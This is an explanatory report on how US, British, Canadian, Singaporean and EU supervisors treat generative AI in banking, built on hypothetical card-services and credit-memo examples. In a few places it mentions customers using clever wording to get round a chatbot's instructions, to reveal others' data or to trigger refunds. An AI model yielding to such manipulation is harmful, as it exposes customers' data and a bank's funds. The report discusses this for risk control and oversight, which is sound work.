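Suppose a bank uses a language model to send each customer complaint to the right team. It could train a small model that writes no text and only calculates a probability for each of ten topics. The guidance probably covers this model, because it is non-generative AI that uses statistical methods to produce quantitative estimates. The bank could instead ask a general-purpose language model to reply with one word, such as "fraud". That model is generative, even though the bank uses it only to choose from a list.

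If 200 of the complaints each month report fraud and each system misses 5% of them, ten customers a month wait in the wrong queue with either system. Read literally, though, the guidance covers only the first system, because the agencies excluded generative "models" rather than generative uses. One could argue that a model restricted to ten answers isn't generating anything in a meaningful sense, and without a definition, the wording doesn't settle the question. But the agencies probably didn't want banks to be able to take a complaint sorter out of the guidance by replacing it with a more powerful and less transparent model, which the literal reading would allow.

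Suppose another language model reads the cash figure on a business's tax return and passes it to a credit model that predicts default. The guidance clearly covers the credit model. It excludes the extractor because the extractor is generative. The extractor might not count as a model under the guidance anyway, since copying a number from a page is not obviously an estimate.

The bank still has to check the number. The agencies say a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs, and they list a "critical assessment of data quality" among the ways to test a model. Suppose the extractor misreads $180,000 as $210,000, and the credit model therefore predicts a 2% chance of default instead of 4%. If the bank would lose 40% of a $500,000 loan after a default, its estimate of the expected loss falls from $8,000 to $4,000. If this happens to 30 loans out of 1,000, the bank underestimates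 its expected losses by $120,000. *Regulatory silence* similarly points out that auditors already follow data from generative AI tools through credit models to the reserves a bank holds against expected losses.

The credit model's validators therefore have good reason to compare a sample of extracted figures with the original tax returns. The guidance does not specify whether they must also validate the extractor, for example by testing it on blurred scans or unusual forms. A bank that tests only the final credit model might miss a fault that appears whenever an applicant uses a particular form.

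The card-services assistant, which talks to customers, is the easiest of the three to classify. The guidance does not cover it because it is generative and produces sentences, not quantitative estimates. Its search function is less clear, since it ranks passages by their similarity to a question without generating any text. The ranking is quantitative, but it is hard to say what the similarity scores estimate. If the bank added a small non-generative model to predict which customers need a human, that model would fit the definition better. The guidance could then apply to the decision to hand over a conversation but not to the answers customers receive.

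An older chatbot that sends prewritten replies is also non-generative AI, so it stays in scope if it is complex enough to count as a model. A generative chatbot is riskier but falls outside the guidance. The 2011 definition also left out the riskier system.

The boundary may also seem odd for generative models that do the work of a scorecard, such as a language model that a bank asks for a borrower's chance of default. Read literally, the footnote excludes such a model, because it makes no exception for generative models that produce numbers. But Open Banker has published the argument that AI which produces quantitative estimates qualifies as a model and falls under model risk management, which would sensibly cover this case.

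The term "agentic" causes a similar problem. Banks have long used fraud models that automatically block a card when a payment looks suspicious, and a broad definition of "agentic" might include these models because they take an action. Bowman's reference to traditional models suggests that the agencies did not mean to exclude ordinary fraud models from the guidance, but a definition would have made this clear.

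### Relief, placeholder or gap?

Some people see the exclusion as relief. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance for creating room for responsible innovation. *Regulatory silence* says most commentators took the exclusion to mean that regulators were stepping back. The text supports this view only in that a bank no longer has to argue about whether its chatbot is a model before deciding how to test it. It does not support using the chatbot without controls. Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote as leaving generative AI subject to the general expectations on risk management and governance that apply to all banks.

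The promise not to criticise banks that depart from the guidance is also less useful here, because the guidance doesn't cover the chatbot. If the card-services assistant gives thousands of customers the wrong deadline, the bank will have to defend its controls on their merits.

Others treat the exclusion as temporary. Davis Polk writes that the principles for AI will come in future guidance, and Goodwin takes the agencies' planned request for information as a sign that formal guidance is coming. The 2026 guidance contains no such promise. In its bulletin, the OCC said only that the agencies would request information and consider "additional measures", and they could do both without publishing guidance on generative AI. Bowman asked in her speech, "What aspects of model risk management should apply to AI?", which also suggests that the agencies had not decided.

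The third view is that the agencies left a gap. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old framework did not fit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to answer without knowing what the examiners consider adequate. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the banking agencies.

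Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was less worried. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) wrote that the guidance stopped short of rules for AI, but that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody can act against a dangerous chatbot, but it doesn't help a bank that wants to know before launch how much testing is enough. There was a real gap on that point in April, especially for smaller banks, which have fewer specialists to design their own tests and less power to demand information from vendors.

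### The missing request for information

In April, the OCC announced a request, due "in the near future," that would cover both model risk management in general and banks' use of AI. The OCC repeated the phrase in its spring risk report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

The request for information does not appear to have come out by early December. The OCC's list of bulletins, which runs to 2 December, includes no such request about AI or model risk. It does include separate proposed guidance on third-party risk, which could matter to banks that buy generative AI from vendors. That proposal was published for comment in September, and the comment period was extended in November.

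There are therefore no final questions to report. Bowman's speech suggests the agencies might ask, for example, what they should expect of banks that use vendors' AI tools and how to weigh AI's risks against its benefits for cybersecurity. In March 2021, regulators asked how financial institutions used, governed and controlled AI, what made it difficult to adopt, and whether clarifications from the agencies would help, according to the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Banks replied before ChatGPT existed, so the agencies can't learn much from those replies about assistants that write their own answers.

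The OCC acted alone in issuing its framework to examiners on 4 November. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, but that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for the systems the agencies had excluded in April.

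## What do US examiners look at when a bank uses generative AI?

US examiners began asking banks about generative AI before any agency had published a framework. In mid-2026 they mostly asked where a bank used AI, what data the systems could reach and who could shut them down. State supervisors published examination material in September, and the OCC published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November. The OCC framework ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

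### Examinations in mid-2026

By June, AI was coming up in every bank examination, according to an unnamed source in a Reuters story in The Daily Record. Examiners asked some questions in writing and others in meetings. Their central concern was that a system might do more, or access more data, than the bank intended. The card-services assistant, for example, needs the bank's fee schedules but not a customer's mortgage file. Examiners also asked whether a system could infer information it was not permitted to access. A model might infer from card payments to a clinic and a pharmacy that a customer is ill, even though the bank never recorded a diagnosis.

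Banks had to show what limited a system's behaviour and its access to data. A technical block is better evidence of such limits than an instruction to the system. For example, a cleverly worded message may get round an instruction not to discuss mortgage files, but an assistant with no connection to the mortgage system can't reveal anything from it.

Examiners wanted to know whether a system had a kill switch and who had the authority to use it. If the assistant starts quoting last year's fees on a Saturday morning, and only the head of card services, who is off until Monday, can shut it down, it could mislead customers in about 13,000 conversations before then.

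They also asked how a bank made sure that its vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards, and whether it had an exit plan in case of a breach at a vendor. In the April guidance, the agencies no longer explicitly requested a vendor contingency plan, so a bank that had prepared only from that text might have had no answer to the question about an exit plan.

The sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks for third-party risk, consumer protection and model risk management. The mention of model risk management is surprising, because the agencies had just excluded generative AI from their guidance on it. The sources may have been thinking of other kinds of AI, or examiners may have kept asking the same questions as before.

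In a speech in May, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve also said banks were relying on existing frameworks, but that regulators should assess whether their guidance "is fit for the future". Campbell's *Bowman* (2026), an American Banker story, reports that in July she called for a lighter regulatory touch for low-risk uses of AI. That requires a way to tell which uses are low-risk, and the OCC tried to provide one in November.

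### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54, gives examiners a framework for evaluating AI in a bank's ordinary business, including customer service and credit decisions. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's new term for AI, and the framework also applies to chatbots without superhuman abilities. The OCC describes it as "more applicable to generative and agentic SI", since the April guidance already covers other AI models.

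The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners, not as a set of requirements for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should scale their work to the importance of each use case and to the bank's size and complexity, so a community bank with one simple chatbot should face a much smaller examination than a national bank with hundreds of systems.

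The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the card-services assistant misstates a deadline, the bank can record the error under compliance or operational risk, as it would if an employee had made it. Banks need not define a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk the board is willing to accept) for AI, although Morrison Foerster notes that a board may choose to. This avoids much duplicate reporting. However, a bank that files AI errors under several headings may not notice that they come from the same model unless someone reviews them together.

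The OCC intends to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. The agency prepared the text with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it, much as a loan officer does with a draft from the credit-memo tool.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, with two of the components belonging to two pillars each. The questions in the table are invented examples of what an examiner might ask about the card-services assistant.

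| Pillar | Component | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it discuss mortgages? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What could a customer lose through a wrong deadline? |
| Control | Model risk management extensions | Who validated it, and did they also build it? |
| Control | Data governance | Who keeps the fee schedules current? |
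| Control | Privacy | How long does the vendor keep customers' messages? |
| Control | Compliance | Which laws apply to its answers about disputes? |
| Control and oversight | Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | Which conversations go to staff? |
| Control and resilience | Cybersecurity | Can a customer trick it into revealing someone else's data? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability | Which executive is responsible for it? |
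| Oversight | Performance monitoring | How soon would the bank notice a wrong fee? |
| Oversight | Reporting and transparency | Which errors does the board hear about? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience | Where do customers go if the bank shuts it down? |
| Assurance | Testing | Does the handover to staff still work after an update? |
| Assurance | Documentation and auditability | Can the bank find what it told a customer in March? |
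| Assurance | Third-party and vendor risk | Does the vendor warn the bank before changing the model? |
| Assurance | Internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the project checked the test results? |

"Assurance" here means evidence that the controls continue to work. For example, if an examiner sees that the assistant can hand conversations to staff, that is a control, and assurance would be a recent test in which 99 of 100 customers who asked for a person reached one.

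### Purpose and records

Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework lists things a bank may write down before it launches a system and after any material change. These include what the system is and isn't for, who or what may start it, which data and systems it can use, which actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it.

The bank might record that its card-services assistant answers questions about fees and disputed payments but gives no advice on loans. Logged-in customers can start a conversation, but other software cannot. The assistant can search the bank's fee schedules, card agreements and dispute procedures but cannot open or change an account. If someone reports fraud, it transfers them to a member of staff. The card-services manager on duty suspends the assistant if a daily test finds a wrong deadline.

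This is short, but an examiner can check it against actual use. If 3% of last month's conversations were about mortgages, either the assistant is answering questions outside its purpose or the bank has extended that purpose without assessing the new use. The OCC also suggests that the bank's inventory could link these limits to the system's owner, the origin of its components and the plans for monitoring and replacing it.

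Deciding how much of each conversation to keep is harder. To investigate a complaint about a deadline the system quoted in March, the bank needs the conversation, the passages the system retrieved, and the versions of the model and standing instructions in use that day. But the OCC's privacy component covers collecting less data and deleting it, and its data governance component covers data an AI system creates, such as logs, outputs and the lists of numbers used for searching documents. Keeping everything preserves the evidence but leaves the bank with a large store of private messages to protect. One reasonable compromise is to remove account numbers and keep the rest until the time for complaints has passed.

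### Human review

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, as the loan officer does with a credit memo. With a "human on the loop", someone watches the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice between them may depend on the possible consequences, how independently the system acts, how easily the bank can reverse a mistake, and how many cases there are.

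Staff could not approve every answer the assistant gives, since reading all the conversations would take roughly 40 full-time employees. The bank could use software to flag 2% of conversations, such as those in which a customer objects to an answer. Reviewing those 4,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 133 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Staff would usually be too late to stop a wrong answer, but they could correct it with the customer, and they could shut down the assistant if they saw the same error several times.

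Approval in advance may be safer, but only if officers read the drafts carefully. An officer who has seen fifty good drafts in a row may sign the next one after a glance. The bank could test for this by planting errors in some drafts, then correcting any that officers miss before the drafts go further. Suppose officers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%. If the tool makes a serious mistake in 4% of its drafts, that catch rate would leave a mistake in about 12 of every 1,000 signed memos. An examiner could learn more from these test results than from a policy stating that an officer reviews every memo.

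### Model risk management and testing

The April guidance excludes generative AI, but in November the OCC gave examiners some of the same principles to consider. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its work to a use case's consequences, how fast it changes, how much its outputs vary for the same input, and how far it relies on vendors' models or continuously changing models.

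The card-services assistant has all four features to some degree. Customers can lose money by trusting it, so people independent of the developers should validate it. Its answers vary, so the validators should ask each test question several times. The vendor may release new versions faster than they can fully test them. They could do a full validation before launch and then run a shorter, fixed set of questions on each new version, repeating the full validation only if the results get worse or the assistant's purpose changes.

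This flexibility is sensible, but a bank could abuse it by "adapting" independence to let developers approve their own work when the validators are busy. That would be fine for a tool that suggests subject lines for internal emails, but for the assistant it would remove the main safeguard of the old guidance. The OCC writes that higher-consequence uses may warrant "more independent validation".

The OCC likewise ties the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing to how important the use is. Because testing belongs to the assurance pillar, it covers the controls around the model as well as the model's answers. For example, testers could switch off the assistant outside business hours and time how long it takes to stop, or put an outdated fee schedule into a test copy of its document store and see whether anyone notices.

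### Monitoring average and rare errors

Under the framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A good average can hide faults that are rare or concentrated in one area. Suppose the bank launches a new card and the assistant gets every conversation about it wrong. If those make up 1% of all conversations, overall accuracy might fall only from 98% to 97%, while 2,000 customers a month get bad information.

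Rare faults are even harder to find. If the assistant reveals another customer's details once in 10,000 conversations, it will do so about 20 times a month. A reviewer who reads 400 conversations chosen at random has a 4% chance of seeing at least one case. To catch faults like this, the bank needs to check every conversation automatically, for example by searching each reply for account numbers that don't belong to the customer. Morrison Foerster describes this part of the framework as "in-line real time observability".

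The bank also has to report the measurements to someone who can act on them. Internal reports may cover incidents, significant changes, exceptions to controls, compensation for customers and "concentrations". If the card-services assistant and the credit-memo tool both use the same vendor's model, reporting on concentrations could help the bank notice a weakness they share.

### Vendors and shutdowns

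The OCC puts vendor risk under assurance, along with testing and audit. This suits generative AI because the bank can't control how the vendor trains its model, but it can collect evidence that the model still works for the bank's customers. It might ask the vendor for notice of changes, test results and a list of subcontractors. If the vendor won't provide something, the bank can do more testing of its own or limit what it uses the model for.

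Some vendors' failures will make the assistant unavailable, and the bank may have to shut it down after a serious error. For more consequential systems, the framework covers plans to detect and contain a failure, suspend the system, continue the service and put right any harm. If half the assistant's roughly 6,700 daily conversations became six-minute phone calls during a shutdown, the bank would need about 40 extra staff every day. The bank would probably do better to keep an older chatbot with prewritten answers ready and test it occasionally.

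The same part of the framework also covers outside AI agents that use the bank's channels. For example, a customer might tell an AI agent to dispute a charge, and the agent might contact the card-services assistant. The agent could send hundreds of messages in a minute, or tell the customer a deadline but omit the assistant's warning that exceptions apply. A bank that tested the assistant only with human customers would not know how well it works with AI agents.

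### Which risk tier does the assistant belong in?

The OCC writes that a bank may classify AI by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Transfer of agency means letting software decide or do what a person otherwise would. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

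The example is useful because banks may be tempted to reserve their strictest controls for their newest technology. But it should not reassure a bank about every drafting tool, because the consequences depend on what readers do with the text. The credit-memo tool writes only internal drafts, but people use those drafts to decide whether to lend $500,000.

The OCC calls its tier definitions illustrative, and banks can use their own. Suppose the imaginary bank has low, medium and high tiers and is considering three versions of the assistant. About 15,000 customers a month pay a $30 late fee, and the second and third versions could handle refund requests.

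| | Only answers | Proposes refunds for staff to approve | Refunds late fees by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The customer | The employee | The assistant |
| Likely harm from a mistake | A lost dispute | A lost dispute or a wrong $30 refund | A lost dispute or a wrong $30 refund |
| Human oversight | Staff review some conversations afterwards | Staff approve each refund | Staff review some conversations and refunds afterwards |
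| Tier | Medium | Medium | High |

Medium is a fair starting point for the answer-only version. Although it takes no action, it is too risky for the low tier because nobody at the bank reads its answers before customers do, and a customer who trusts a wrong deadline could lose a valid $900 claim. A more cautious bank might reasonably choose the high tier, but most answers concern small fees, and the bank can often compensate a customer it has misled.

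The reason for moving the refunding version to the high tier is that the assistant can now alter accounts, which makes it agentic, and can repeat a mistake very quickly. A single mistaken refund costs the bank $30, much less than a missed deadline may cost a customer. But if customers share wording that makes the assistant refund anybody, the bank could lose $450,000 in a month by repaying all 15,000 fees.

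That maximum assumes separate banking software limits the assistant to refunding one late fee per account each month. If its login allows it to post any credit to any account, the possible loss is far greater, even if its instructions mention only late fees. The OCC treats the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. The bank should therefore classify the assistant by what its permissions allow as well as by what the developers expect it to do. If the limit is firm and the assistant has a good record over several months, the bank could reasonably consider moving it back to medium.

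If human oversight counts toward a system's classification, a bank could lower the system's tier by adding an employee who approves 600 refunds a day without looking at them. It would be safer to classify the system as if nobody were checking it, then record separately how much the checks reduce the risk, with evidence that they work.

### Will banks treat the framework as voluntary?

The OCC says it is not creating new expectations. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the document does not bind banks like a rule, but that they "typically comply closely with such guidance". Both statements can be true, because a bank that could legally ignore the framework may still follow it, knowing that its examiners have read it.

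The wording makes the denial more credible. The OCC mostly writes that banks "may" or "could" do something, and its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) used much the same disclaimer about enforceable standards for the April guidance. Recent federal policies have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, as the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat complained in October.

Such disclaimers seem to have limited effect, since examiners and some advisers treated the 2011 guidance almost as law. State of AI's *Regulated industry AI compliance overlay*, an anonymous online guide for businesses, calls it "binding supervisory guidance". The new framework could be treated the same way. Once examiners have a list of sixteen components, a cautious compliance department will probably document all sixteen even for low-risk tools, such as one that suggests email subject lines, which would recreate the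 paperwork the agencies said they wanted to reduce.

An examiner who criticised a bank merely for having no document headed "permitted use" would be going against the framework. But if the bank can't show that its assistant quotes the right dispute deadline, that is a real weakness, and the examiner can object to it without relying on the framework. Most banks would be sensible to treat the components as a list of likely questions and answer them from records they already keep, adding new records only where a system could do serious harm.

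Examiners will need a fair amount of technical knowledge to make this distinction consistently. An examiner who doesn't understand why a language model's answers vary may find it easier to ask for a document than to judge a test. Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, where federal and state supervisors coordinate, has told Congress about several AI training opportunities for examiners.

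### What state examiners may ask

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state regulators, published material for examiners on 16 September, seven weeks before the OCC did. Its news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes a resource for assessing the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. Pape reports that the resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) contrasts its coverage of generative AI with the federal guidance on model risk.

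Including non-banks partly addresses a 2025 complaint from the Consumer Bankers Association that banks' competitors faced less scrutiny. Examiners could now ask a state-licensed lender with a chatbot similar questions to those they ask a state-chartered bank. But each state still supervises its own institutions, so the questions may vary from state to state.

Even if a bank says it uses no AI, state examiners could still ask for its lists of software, vendors and approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). The bank may have overlooked AI that arrived with a vendor's software update, or staff may have used unapproved generative tools. For example, a small bank might buy call-centre software in 2024 and find in 2026 that it has begun suggesting replies to staff. Because the bank never decided to adopt generative AI, it would not have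 assessed the risk or added the tool to an AI inventory.

These requests are especially useful for smaller banks, which buy most of their software and may have no AI specialist. They also take little work to answer, since a bank should already know what software it runs. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes the states as giving banks "expectations for documenting how they use it", language that the OCC took care to avoid.

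### The gap at credit unions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the oversight of AI in finance in May 2025. It found that regulators were mostly applying existing laws and guidance to AI and had not written new rules. The GAO was more concerned about the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (lenders owned by their members), than about the other regulators.

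The GAO found that the NCUA's guidance on model risk was limited in scope and detail, and recommended extending it to more of the models credit unions use. The NCUA generally agreed. Unlike the banking agencies, the NCUA also lacked the power to examine technology vendors, a power the GAO had been asking Congress to consider granting since 2015. If thirty credit unions buy the same chatbot, the NCUA can ask each of them about it, but without that power it can't inspect the company that makes it, and small credit unions are unlikely to know much more than the vendor tells them.

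The NCUA did not join the three banking agencies when they rewrote their guidance in April 2026. A credit union could use the new guidance for its credit scorecards, but the guidance does not explain how to test a chatbot.

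## What do supervisors outside the United States expect?

British and Canadian supervisors include language models in their general expectations on model risk. Singapore has written separate AI guidelines, and the EU has a law that places strict requirements on credit scoring and light ones on most chatbots. The British expectations have applied since 2024 and parts of the EU law since 2025, but banks have until 2027 or later to meet the new Canadian expectations and Singaporean guidelines.

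### Britain: one set of principles for all models

The main British text is *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. The statement took effect on 17 May 2024 and asks banks to identify their models and classify them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them carefully, validate them independently, and limit the harm from any remaining weaknesses. These principles apply to vendors' models as well as a bank's own, "regardless of technology".

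The statement covers only UK-incorporated firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the PRA narrowed the scope to these firms after consultation. Because this criterion has little to do with chatbots, a large bank with approved credit models also has to apply the principles to its customer assistant, while a smaller bank that uses the standard capital formula could buy the same assistant without having to apply them.

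The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that processes input data into output, and the output can be qualitative. The 2011 US definition allowed only the inputs to be qualitative. A language model calculates with numbers and produces sentences, so it fits the British definition much better. The PRA applies its principles to models used "to inform business decisions". The credit-memo tool clearly meets that condition, because the bank uses the memo to decide whether to lend. A bank could argue that a reply about a dispute deadline informs only the customer's decision, but that argument is weak because the bank relies on the reply to do work its call-centre staff would otherwise do.

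The PRA expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. Its expectations are not rules, but it can hold that manager to account. It also expects banks to assess themselves against its principles every year. The OCC does not expect this under its November framework.

The PRA asks for much the same validation, documentation and monitoring as US supervisors did in 2011. It discusses AI mainly as a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for building models. A validator therefore has a duty to test the card-services assistant but gets little advice on how to test it for false statements.

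The PRA and the Bank of England kept to this approach after 2023. In feedback on an earlier discussion paper, they reported that most respondents thought the model risk principles were sufficient for AI, though some wanted parts clarified. In April 2024 they told ministers that their supervision was "technology-agnostic". But in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for waiting to see what happened.

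### Canada: a definition that includes chatbots

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks. Its *Guideline E-23*, published in final form in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. It revises a 2017 version that applied to deposit-taking institutions. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI can more closely supervise a bank that manages its models badly.

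Munipalle's letter on behalf of OSFI responds to comments on the draft *Guideline E-23*. OSFI had proposed giving institutions 12 months to prepare, and commenters had asked for three years. The final date gives them about 20 months.

OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data "to generate results". Those results can be text, so no one has to decide whether a sentence counts as a quantitative estimate. Commenters complained that the definition was too broad, but Munipalle replied that OSFI had left it "intentionally broad".

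OSFI instead limits the burden through risk ratings. A bank identifies all its models, then exempts those with negligible inherent risk from most of the requirements. Inherent risk, which is the risk before the bank adds any controls, depends on factors such as a model's complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data, and its effects on customers. The bank also tracks the risk that remains after controls, but OSFI does not expect this to determine how strictly the bank governs the model. A Canadian bank therefore can't lower the card-services assistant's risk rating just by adding a nominal human check.

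Commenters asked whether low-risk uses of a generative model, such as summarising documents or writing marketing emails with ChatGPT, could be exempt from the requirements for high-risk models. Munipalle left each institution to decide, based on how it uses the model. This is sensible, because the same tool could summarise a staff survey or a loan file, but it leaves banks without a list of low-risk uses.

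For models that carry real risk, OSFI wants people independent of the developers to review the design, data, limits and performance. The model's risk rating determines how often and how deeply they do so. They should also review the model after a change to it or its supporting components, a significant change in the data, or a breach of a performance threshold. For the assistant, such triggers could include a new version of the vendor's model, a rewritten fee schedule, or a week in which it gave wrong deadlines. OSFI also wants models to be "appropriately explainable" for their intended use, and lets the standard vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and impact on customers.

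OSFI is unusually specific about records. It lists six items to record for every model a bank identifies: an ID, a name and description, the risk rating, the owner, the developer, and the origin, such as a vendor. For models with more than negligible risk, a bank must record eleven more, including the version, approved uses, limitations, dependencies, data sources, and dates of the last and next reviews. For the assistant, the dependencies would include the vendor's language model and the search function.

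OSFI expects a bank to monitor a model's performance, usage, inputs and outside dependencies, "for example, version updates". The bank should also define thresholds for breaches and criteria for deciding which changes are material, but OSFI sets no numerical values. The bank also needs a plan for when the model fails or becomes unavailable.

OSFI makes few concessions for vendors' models. Commenters asked what to do if a vendor refuses to share enough documentation, and Munipalle answered that each institution has to make sure it gets enough, which small banks will struggle to do. Munipalle also said that institutions should have controls to assess whether a vendor's product is "producing an appropriate response". This is more realistic, because a bank can do it with its own tests.

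The commenters also wanted a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deploying them. OSFI refused, though a bank may adopt an exceptions policy that allows "limited and specific applications" before validation is complete. The commenters also asked about vendors who build on another company's model, such as a call-centre software vendor whose product contains another company's language model. OSFI wrote no special provision for this, but Munipalle said that a review of the vendor's product should include the models that feed into it.

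### Singapore: separate guidelines for AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed selected banks' practices in mid-2024, before it told banks what to do. It published the good practices it found in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). At the time, the banks used generative AI mainly to help staff, not in applications that dealt directly with customers. The review is therefore better evidence of how banks organised the work than of how well they could control a customer chatbot.

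Most of the banks identified AI by extending their existing definitions of a model. Some said that uncertain outputs were a source of risk in both AI and conventional models, and they usually considered this uncertainty when deciding whether a system was AI. This test is useful for the card-services assistant, whose outputs are uncertain whether or not they are quantitative. Model risk staff often had the final say on what counted as AI, which reduces the danger that a system's owner will label it a productivity tool to avoid validation.

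The banks assessed a system's risk by its impact on the bank and other people, its complexity, and how much the bank relied on it. The card-services assistant would score fairly high on all three, but the credit-memo tool would score lower on reliance if officers actually check the drafts.

Before deploying AI, banks had it either independently validated or reviewed by another developer, depending on the risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* reports that MAS also covered stress tests, checks on particular groups of people, simulated attacks, performance thresholds and monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's behaviour. Most banks kept an inventory recording where and for what purpose they had approved each use of AI.

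MAS turned this work into proposed guidelines in November 2025. Fintech News Singapore reported that the draft covered inventories, testing, monitoring and change management, with controls in proportion to the risk. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert notes that these include generative AI and AI agents.

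The final guidelines take effect in two stages, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, which cover oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, which cover controls over the AI life cycle and the capabilities needed to manage AI. MAS guidelines carry no penalties of their own, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risk.

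The order makes sense because a bank can't test systems it doesn't know it has. But it also means a bank's chatbot could be properly listed and rated for a year before MAS expects the full set of testing and monitoring controls. A bank whose customers already use its chatbot would be unwise to wait that long.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing risks from third-party AI among the main expectations. Institutions remain accountable for AI systems they buy, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Tan also reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will consult in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance.

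Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two publications from March 2026 that give Singaporean banks more practical help. MAS released a toolkit developed with financial firms, which includes a handbook and case studies, and the local banks' association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. This division of labour is sensible because the industry can revise its handbooks when testing methods improve, while the supervisor's expectations stay the same. Hong Kong has also issued separate expectations for customer-facing generative AI.

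### The EU: a law about uses

The EU's AI Act is binding, and authorities can fine companies that break it. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not detecting fraud. PYMNTS's *Treasury Sets New AI Guardrails for Banks and FinTechs* summarises the duties for high-risk uses as documentation, transparency, human oversight and continuous monitoring. The system's supplier must also check that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it, and a bank that builds its own credit-scoring AI counts as the supplier.

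The card-services assistant does not assess anyone's credit. For a chatbot like it, the Act's main requirement is that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026. The bank could comply by adding one sentence to the start of each conversation, even if the assistant gave customers the wrong dispute deadline. Other laws require the bank to get the deadline right.

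A small change to the assistant's job could make it high-risk, even if the underlying language model stayed the same. If the bank let it review customers' income and recommend whether to grant their requests for higher card limits, it would be helping to assess their creditworthiness. The credit-memo tool is harder to classify. The Act's category concerns individuals, not companies, but a memo on a small business may also assess its owner's personal finances.

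The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The proposal would leave the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot largely unchanged.

Banks had detailed duties on governance, lending and outsourcing before the Act. The European Banking Authority compared these with the Act's requirements and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected that combining the two would take banks some effort. The Act makes this easier by letting banks meet some duties, such as parts of the requirements on quality management and monitoring, through the internal governance that banking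 law already requires. The comparison focused on credit scoring, so it offers little guidance on validating a chatbot.

The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in 2025, includes expectations for machine learning in models that banks use to calculate capital. On generative AI, however, the ECB has mostly gathered information and commented on what it found, as in its 2025 workshops and Machado's speech.

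Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has issued non-binding guidance that places language models within a bank's existing controls on information technology, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*. Those controls fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding regulation on keeping financial firms' technology secure and running. DORA suits the parts of the assistant that can break or be attacked, and its rules on outside suppliers are useful when a vendor provides the model. But an assistant can run without interruption and still misstate a deadline, so a German bank that makes its IT department solely responsible for the assistant may leave its answers unchecked.

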